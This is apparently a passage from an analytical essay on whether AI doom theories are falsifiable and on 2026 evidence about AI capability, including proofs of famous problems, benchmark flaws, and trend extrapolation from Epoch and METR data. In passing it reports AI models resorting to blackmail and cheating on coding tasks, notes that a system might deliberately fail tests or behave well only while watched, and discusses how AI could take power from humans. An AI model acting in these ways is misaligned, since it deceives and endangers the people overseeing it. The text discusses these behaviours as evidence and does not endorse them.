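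Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his detailed AI forecasts, thought it was wrong to call MIRI's theories unfalsifiable. He argued that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that predicts the same observations, which makes the rival equally unfalsifiable. If pessimists and optimists both expect AI to become very capable, and disagree only about what it will do after that, they will see the same things until it is basically too late. The lack of a test is bad luck for everyone and counts against neither side. Kokotajlo still thought it was fair to ask whether MIRI avoided bets and specific predictions. He thought it did better on this than the average intellectual, but worse than some others who worry about AI.

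One participant answered that falsifiability is not symmetric, and compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he won't. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute the second theory, but another day without him would refute neither. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects Jesus to return must give at least a small probability to his returning tomorrow, so each day without him is slight evidence against his return, and enough such days would nearly refute it.

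They were both right, because they meant different things by "falsifiable". In Popper's sense, which is the usual one, a theory can be falsifiable while its denial isn't. But evidence that raises the probability of a theory always lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. How quickly that evidence accumulates depends on what the believer expected. Suppose someone is 50% confident that superintelligence will arrive some day, and thinks that if it will, it has a 1% chance of arriving each year until it does. A century without it should lower her confidence to 27%. If she thinks the yearly chance is 0.01%, the same century should lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point. A believer who never states a rate can always claim afterwards to have had a very low one in mind.

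### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett later made his case at greater length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The book's central theory is that current training methods would give powerful AI systems preferences very unlike ours, and that the systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues argue that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about earlier systems.

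Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix lists cases from earlier systems that they think show alien drives, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human behaviour, so it fits a theory of human drives better. They add that a theory of alien drives would most naturally predict AI plotting to kill everyone, but the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it doing so.

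This reply is hard to reconcile with the charge in the essay's title, because if well-behaved chatbots count against the theory, then the theory does make predictions about present systems. The essay's more precise criticism concerns how Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory. It argues that they failed to foresee language models that would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with such models all along.

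In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answered the essay point by point. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If so, we would expect no takeover attempts whether the doom theory was true or false, and their absence tells us little. But this also means that good behaviour by today's models can't test the theory. S.K. had a better example of an alien drive than blackmail in the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models have shown, because it is hard to connect with any human vice.

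Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AI to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. They say that most goals that might lead somebody to share cookies could be sinister, but that nobody should believe the co-worker has such a goal without specific evidence. The comparison works against anyone who infers hostility from friendliness, but it works less well as reassurance, because people know from long experience that co-workers hardly ever poison each other and have no experience of superintelligence.

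A valid argument about AI risk is only as good as its premises, and experiments can support or undermine a premise about what training does to a system's preferences. It can therefore make sense to answer a logical argument by asking for data, which one reader of Barnett and colleagues thought silly. The reader objected that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, since the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable.

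*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post by someone who expects iterative development to make AI safe, largely agrees that pessimists' predictions are unfalsifiable. If today's models behave well, pessimists can say that a superintelligence will be different, and if later models behave well, they can say that those models are pretending. The post attributes much of the disagreement to people's priors and asks safety researchers for verifiable claims that could change its writer's mind in either direction.

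The essay came from the people who run Mechanize, an AI company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, and other readers questioned their motives. Barnett admitted that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his, but said he had formed them earlier and had argued for them in public since at least 2023. Another reader noted that MIRI's staff also earn their living from one side of the question. These financial interests are a good reason to check both sides' claims carefully, but they don't make an argument about evidence any weaker.

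### From motives to capability

The essay also offers little support to people who doubt that AI will become superintelligent, since Mechanize's founders would hardly have set out to automate all valuable work if they thought machines could never do it. In the earlier discussion, Barnett had said he didn't disagree with Yudkowsky if the claim was only that superintelligence is possible, that people will one day develop it, and that they should be cautious. A review of the book by the national-security publication Lawfare similarly called its central thesis unproven, but the three open questions it listed didn't include whether superhuman AI is possible. They were how hard it is to align AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

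Capabilities are also easier to test than motives. A hostile system might behave well while people are watching, but a system that can't prove theorems can't fake a new and correct proof. Testers need new problems because a system might have memorised the answers to old ones. Success at a new task shows that the system can do it, whatever its motives, but failure is less conclusive because a capable system might fail on purpose.

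Believers and sceptics also disagree about what will happen before superintelligence, so they can test their views before it arrives. Someone who expects AI to lead on every front by 2035 should expect it to overtake people on many more fronts by 2030, including some where it has been improving slowly. Someone who thinks progress will level off below the human level on certain fronts can say which ones. Kokotajlo complained that MIRI had predicted AGI when most people denied it was coming, and that once those people had accepted it, they called the rest of MIRI's theory unfalsifiable. On his account, the part of the theory about capability had rivals that made different predictions and did worse.

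Part of the complaint still applies. One participant in that discussion reviewed a 2007 MIRI blog post and found claims that an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. The participant thought these claims had held up very well but that nothing could have refuted them. Even if Claude had had no charm in 2025, a charming AI would still have been possible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects on similar grounds to imagining technology so powerful that it resembles magic, because nobody can argue about its limits.

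### When people rescue a theory

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that when an observation contradicts a good theory, scientists usually keep its core and change one of the assumptions around it. By the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory of gravity implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. In 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place.

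Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what astronomers predicted. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another unknown planet, Vulcan, lay close to the sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both times, Le Verrier had defended the existing theory by proposing an unseen planet, which was respectable because astronomers could use his proposal to decide where to look. It would have stopped being respectable if he had responded to every failed search by claiming that Vulcan was smaller and darker than he had thought.

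Lakatos called a series of theories progressive if its changes led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if the changes only explained away failures. Vinge's deadline for superhuman intelligence passed in 2023. Moving it to 2040 without adding anything only explains away the failure. But a believer could instead say that Vinge underestimated the computing power required, and predict what AI will do at each level of computing power between now and 2040, which critics could check.

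Sceptics can make the same mistake. A sceptic might have said in 2015 that no machine could write a decent essay without real understanding, and then decided, once machines wrote decent essays, that essays had never required understanding. She may be right. But unless she also names something that does require understanding and predicts that machines will still fail at it in 2030, she is only rescuing her theory, like someone who explains the failure to find Vulcan by supposing that the planet is darker than expected.

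### Untestable claims can be true

Some claims are untestable in principle because no observation could count for or against them. An example is the claim that a machine will have deeper insights than any human, but that these insights will never affect anything it says or does. Other claims are untestable only for now. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists first detected them in 2015. Claims about how a superintelligence would treat people may be of this kind. People can also defend a testable claim by reinterpreting it every time it fails. Lakatos called this degeneration, and Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of it.

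None of this shows that a claim is false. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* makes this point about the arguments for doom, and the all-fronts claim shows why it holds. Without a task list or a deadline, nobody can refute either "AI will some day surpass humans on all fronts" or "AI will never surpass humans on all fronts". Yet once the words have a definite meaning, one of the two must be true, because each denies the other. Gravitational waves were real throughout the 99 years between their prediction and their first detection. People can also defend a true claim badly. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was flawed, but other mathematicians proved the theorem about a century later.

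Tests can't strongly support an untestable claim. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will some day surpass people on all fronts must therefore get most of that confidence from an argument, such as the one with five premises, and must be at least 99% sure of every premise it needs. Someone who is 99% sure that it never will needs an equally good argument, and the attempted impossibility proofs don't provide one.

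## Where AI surpasses people now and where it does not

A claim about present systems is easier to test than one about the future, because testers can give a person and a machine the same task and compare the results. In 2026, AI matched or beat people in several difficult areas and did badly in others.

AI's most impressive results have been in mathematics. Epoch AI collected the FrontierMath problems from mathematicians to test AI, and put the hardest in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of that tier. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two groups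 had checked and confirmed a proof of that even more famous problem.

Outside mathematics, Hackenburg and colleagues pitted AI against professional persuaders (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Help Net Security reported how often OpenAI's agents needed help with long jobs (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

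| Task | Human comparison | AI's result | Date | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | No accepted proof in 167 years | Correct proof, found by Claude and a mathematician | November 2026 | Lean and Mathlib groups |
| Solve the Navier–Stokes problem | Open for about 90 years | Proof that mathematicians believe is correct | September 2026 | OpenAI, then outside mathematicians |
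| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematicians wrote the problems | 97.6% | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Persuade people and raise donations | Debate champions, professional canvassers | More persuasive than the champions, nearly three times as effective as the canvassers | June 2026 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | People can solve all of them | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model | September 2026 | ARC Prize Foundation |
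| Answer open-ended research questions | The researchers who had posed them | The researchers rejected both results | July 2026 | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Finish jobs of four to eight hours alone | None given | People had to step in on over half of the successful jobs | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Write a proof that people can follow | Ordinary mathematical papers | "Virtually unreadable", several mathematicians told NPR | September 2026 | Outside mathematicians |

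The persuasion result suggests that AI's lead extends beyond mathematics and programming. The canvassers were professionals, and the donations were real money. But AI could be better than people at getting a stranger to donate and still be worse at keeping a difficult client for ten years, which is a much bigger job.

The two research results are harder to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering but still didn't produce findings that the original researchers would accept. But there were only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge new answers harshly. Anthropic has also released stronger models since July.

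### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation published both of Astra's scores on the same day, so the model didn't improve between them. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. It describes the game to the model, carries out the move the model chooses, and repeats this until the game ends. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game something also has to determine how much of the earlier play it sees.

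Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. Its score rose to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use OpenAI's features for managing the record of earlier play.

The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher figure is arguably more relevant for comparing AI with people, because people are allowed to remember a game however they like, and the all-fronts claim is about AI systems, which include the software around the model. The higher figure would mean less if engineers had tuned that software to this kind of puzzle, since people would then have done part of the thinking. Even a score of 99.9% can't show that Astra is better than people at these games, because people can already solve all of them and a machine can at most match them on this measure.

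### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even integers. Riemann conjectured that every other point where it equals zero is a complex number with real part 1/2. Mathematicians have since proved many results that assume he was right.

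On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written, so nobody could check it by reading.

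A computer can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, but it would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools therefore checked Alpöge's theorem against the standard wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and found that they matched. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof relied on no extra unproven assumptions. In case Lean itself had a bug, the checkers also ran the proof through several other programs. Mint reports that two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

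On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Common Dreams was therefore out of date when it called the claim unverified in its article about Alexandr Wang's reaction. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had checked the code on his own computer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. These checks leave very little doubt that the proof is valid.

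The certificate covers only Riemann's original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised version, which concerns a wider family of functions. Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls the generalised version "vastly more important" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the original hypothesis, still hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and no journal has yet published a full human-readable account.

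### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a smooth flow of fluid in three dimensions can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the system consisted of 10,000 AI agents working under mathematicians' direction. They found the proof in 88 hours and needed another 17 to write and check the Lean version, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*

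The Lean code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct. In November, AFP's *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* still reported that mathematicians hadn't fully vetted the proof.

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution uses a finely tuned outside force to stir the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording allows a smooth force of this kind, so OpenAI can say that it has solved the official problem. But many mathematicians cared more about whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved that it can, with heavy use of AI. Their Lean proof, some 600,000 lines long, assumes that a certain numerical profile exists. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes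 Proof*, reported the next day that the two mathematicians hadn't yet released the profile, so outsiders couldn't confirm the result.

### Whether the machine beat the mathematicians

A correct proof doesn't by itself show that AI is better than people at research mathematics. Mathematicians had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium Prize problem solved, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close. OpenAI began its main effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster suspects that it also knew which approach he and Alpöge were taking, and OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Either way, OpenAI's agents finished first, but Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were also using AI, might have finished a little later.

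OpenAI also set its model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and in September it announced a solution to one. NPR estimates that the computing for that solution would have cost about $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, enough to pay a mathematician $100,000 a year for 60 to 100 years. The cost hardly matters if we are only comparing who thinks better, but it does matter under the definition in Grace and colleagues' survey, which required machines to be cheaper as well as better.

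The Riemann proof was a joint effort. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and pointed the search towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics, and he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes this kind of partnership as "centaur science". Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, told AFP that Claude seemed to be working "more like a tool" than a machine god. That may understate Claude's contribution, but nobody knows whether it would have found the proof without Alpöge.

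It is also not certain that people needed AI for this result. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, didn't think any human was about to find Alpöge's proof. But on the day Alpöge released it, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft of a different proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had used no AI and had shown his work to other mathematicians months before. They are still checking whether it is correct.

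AI is clearly worse than people at explaining what it has proved. Gómez-Serrano complained that OpenAI's 166-page paper doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". This shortcoming is serious because mathematicians want to understand why a statement is true and to use the ideas elsewhere.

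Mathematicians also invent concepts, which they call theory building. Nobody could subtract three from two, for instance, until somebody had thought of negative numbers. Researchers who analyzed OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas in it. Keating's first impression was that the new proof uses "completely different ingredients", while early reviewers described a plan to transfer methods from another famous set of problems, the Weil conjectures, to the whole numbers. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is conceptually new. It could take mathematicians years to find out whether AI has caught up with people at theory building.

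### Wang's argument from mathematics to everything else

Wang thinks the Riemann proof has settled the question of intelligence for nearly every field. His argument starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for teenagers. He says its hardest problems take more intellect than everyday engineering or business does. The models still couldn't do those jobs well, but Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". In his view, the models lacked knowledge of particular fields and the ability to act as agents. Researchers spent the next two years supplying these, and AI came close to mastering programming.

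He expects the same to happen again on a larger scale. Since the Riemann hypothesis was harder than the hardest problems in almost any other field, he argues, AI must already be intelligent enough to solve those too. He grew up in Los Alamos, where physicists built the atomic bomb, and Business Today reports that he calls the bomb a "homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. He concludes that AI lacks only know-how and experimentation.

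But Wang ranks problems by how hard they are for people, and the same problems aren't necessarily hard for machines. Most people find it easier to recognise a friend in a crowd than to multiply two twenty-digit numbers, yet computers could multiply such numbers decades before they could recognise faces. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

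Mathematics also suits machines because they can check their work. An agent can use the proof assistant Lean to check whether a proof is valid, so it can fail thousands of times and lose only computing time. Hospital managers have no program that can check whether merging two departments was wise, and they can't try the merger thousands of times to find out.

Wang's own history also gives reason for caution. If the models of December 2024 were already intelligent enough for everyday business, then for two years they could not do work for which they supposedly had the intelligence. Know-how is a large part of being good at a job. A brilliant graduate with no nursing experience is a worse nurse than an ordinary one with twenty years on the wards, and the same would be true of a brilliant machine. AI may take far longer to acquire some kinds of know-how than it took to learn programming, particularly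 if nobody has written them down.

Wang replies that AI research is less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will soon automate it and become superhuman at improving themselves. They could then remove their own remaining weaknesses, much as Chalmers imagined. This might happen, and Understanding AI notes that the proof resembles the mathematical optimisation used to make models more capable. But Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on AI research directly, and the agents could do the engineering without reaching results that the researchers would accept. Those agents were weaker than the November models. The Riemann proof can't show whether Wang is right about AI research, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out.

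The proof counts against sceptics who thought that AI could only recombine what people had written and so would never solve a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years. They now have to explain how it did so or argue that Alpöge supplied the vital part. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says, in a post that Common Dreams quotes, that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming", which goes much further than the evidence allows.

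### Why a lead on a benchmark may not carry over to real work

A flawed benchmark can make a model's score too low or too high. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software, and companies competed on it for a long time. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which made the models' scores too low. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which would make their scores too high. The two errors don't cancel out, because one model may have been trained on more of the answers than another.

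FrontierMath had errors too, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed them in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Astra's 97.6% comes from the corrected set, so it is more trustworthy than earlier scores. A score this high also leaves almost no room for improvement, and Epoch has declared the tier saturated.

Even a flawless benchmark may leave out most of a job. Its problems usually come with clear instructions and a correct answer, while employees often have to work out what the problem is. They also have to keep working for weeks without letting one mistake ruin everything that follows.

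Suppose a job has 50 steps and fails if any mistake is left uncorrected. An AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time but never notices its mistakes. A person gets 97% of steps right at first but catches and corrects nine-tenths of her mistakes. On a benchmark that tests single steps without allowing corrections, the agent scores 99% and the person 97%. Over the whole job, the agent succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50). The person's error rate falls to 0.3% a step after corrections, so she succeeds about 86% of the time.

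The numbers are invented, and an agent that learned to check its work would do much better. But they show how a machine can outscore people on a test and still do worse than them at the job, and why it matters that people had to step in on so many of OpenAI's longer tasks.

### Smith's case that superintelligence is already here

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, doesn't think AI has to surpass people on every front to be superintelligent. In March 2026, months before either of the Millennium Prize proofs, he argued that it already was. Computers have had superhuman memory and speed for decades. In the 1970s mathematicians used one to prove the four-colour theorem by checking more cases than any person could. But computers lacked a command of language and concepts. Once language models had roughly human ability at these, AI could combine that ability with a computer's memory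 and speed to do things no human can. It can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and extract many of the main conclusions, and it can be an expert in every subject at once.

Smith admits that people are still better than AI at some things. But he points out that chimpanzees have better working memories than we do, and that his rabbit can distinguish sounds more finely than he can. Nobody concludes from this that humans aren't really intelligent. These weaknesses also didn't stop humans from taking over the planet, so an AI system could take it from us without being better at everything.

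This is a good argument about power, but it does less to show that AI is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, because Smith thinks AI is only about as good as people at taste, judgement and conversation, which cover many domains of interest. He also listed what AI would need before it could defeat humanity: permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole chain that produces AI. Any healthy adult has the first two abilities in some form, since people remember last year and can usually find their way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

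His more original suggestion is that AI may never get much better than people on some fronts, because people are already close to the best possible performance. He gives this only a "nonzero chance". Evolution may have specialised people in finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and communicating them in language. That would explain why AI had improved so much at mathematics, coding and forecasting over the previous year while ordinary conversation with a chatbot seemed no more intelligent. Smith gives the example of Terence Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch.

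Lunch is a persuasive example because there is little to get right, but judgement in general is a less persuasive one. If nearly everyone were close to the best possible judgement, people would differ very little, yet some investors, doctors and managers have far better judgement than others. The best of them might be near the limit, but Smith gives no evidence that they are. Another explanation for why chatbots don't seem cleverer is that most conversations don't require much cleverness. A good model and a brilliant one will give much the same answer to an easy question.

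Smith's idea makes a testable prediction. If humans are near the maximum at communicating in language, AI shouldn't be able to beat the best human communicators by much. Three months after his essay, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. Persuasion is only part of communication, and canvassers may not be the best persuaders. Still, the result shows considerable room above human performance in an area where Smith thought there might be little.

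## Whether past progress justifies extrapolation

No test held in 2026 can settle whether AI will overtake people where it still trails, so forecasters extrapolate, meaning they continue a measured trend beyond the data. This can work very well over a short period but fail over a long one. Suppose a boy has grown 6 cm a year between the ages of four and ten and is now 140 cm tall. He will probably grow about 6 cm next year too, but the same trend would make him 3.2 metres tall at forty.

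An extrapolation is reasonable when the measure keeps its meaning, the series is long, people know what causes the trend and expect that cause to persist, and the forecast stays close to the data. Parents with a perfect measure of their son's height and six years of readings still can't extrapolate to his height at age forty, because that is thirty years past the data and they know that children stop growing.

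People who extrapolate AI progress mostly use two series, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models keep outgrowing their benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. Epoch AI gets round this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the method puts every model's capability, C, and every benchmark's difficulty, D, on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

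score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27% and a model at 150 should score 73%.

Epoch set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among models without this feature rose by only 6 points a year.

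The index is a fairly stable measure. Epoch intends a 10-point jump to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that other things people care about may not rise in step with it. The series is short because it leaves out models from before 2023, as a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* complained. Its pace has also changed once already. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, so extending the earlier trend would have underestimated progress.

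One known cause of the trend is spending on computing power, which can't keep growing at its present rate for long. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic alone would be spending over $10 trillion a year by late 2030, nearly a tenth of what the world now produces. Progress would have to slow before then unless better algorithms made up the difference.

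At 14 points a year, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise 70 points in five years, but nobody knows what score would mean that AI had passed people at everything, which makes it hard to predict when that would happen. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to place humans on the same scale and found that a single axis doesn't work, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. In November 2026, Epoch's own staff made a more direct comparison by giving six models real tasks from their work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

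### METR's time horizons

METR uses a unit that is easier to grasp, the time a task takes a skilled person. It collected 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed professionals on many of them. AI agents then attempt each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for a model's chance of success, which simplifies to

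p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1, it should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

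*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurement with more tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affected these figures. The new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster.

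Epoch's index supports the estimate of the recent pace. When Epoch launched it, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days. But both organisations test many of the same models, largely on tasks that a computer can mark, so they could both miss the same things.

Small differences in the doubling time greatly change a long forecast. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it will reach that length in late 2027, and if it doubles every 196 days, in early 2030.

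Neither date deserves much trust, because METR has no task longer than 30 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In March 2026 METR also corrected a calculation error that had inflated some recent horizons, lowering them by up to 20%.

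Even the 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have *fallen* to 9 hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon was about 7 hours. For a typical model, METR estimates that the choice of tasks makes the horizon uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction.

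Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they say there is no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern.

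Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Believers can answer that a factor of 100 is only 6.6 doublings, or less than four years at one doubling every seven months. This is a good reply where a similar exponential trend exists, and METR has found such trends in several other fields. It doesn't help with work that nobody can measure this way, such as keeping a difficult client, and METR's agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

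### Before the bend

Suppose something starts at 1 and doubles every period. After t periods it has reached

E = 2^t

An S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, can start at 1 and grow at almost the same rate but never exceed a ceiling, K:

S = K / (1 + (K − 1)/2^t)

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
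| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five periods the curves are within about 3% of each other, but by the fifteenth the exponential is more than thirty times higher than the lower S-curve. An S-curve bends when it reaches half its ceiling, where it is still half as high as the exponential. That gap is about as large as the uncertainty in one of METR's readings. Several readings would show the bend more clearly, but only once the curve was close to bending.

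METR rejects an S-curve for its own data because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, tiny differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, and it matched them more closely than an exponential did. The curve's growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. METR's estimates for the best models around that date were about 100 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of about twice that, or a little over three hours. The paper is dated 4 February 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the next day, and its horizon was at least twice that ceiling, even with the public tasks excluded.

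Ge and colleagues said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that data alone couldn't rule out either curve. They also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, and reasoning takes off as basic ability flattens, so their product looks exponential for a while. In this model, growth in basic ability began to slow in November 2024, and growth in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. After that, progress would need another breakthrough.

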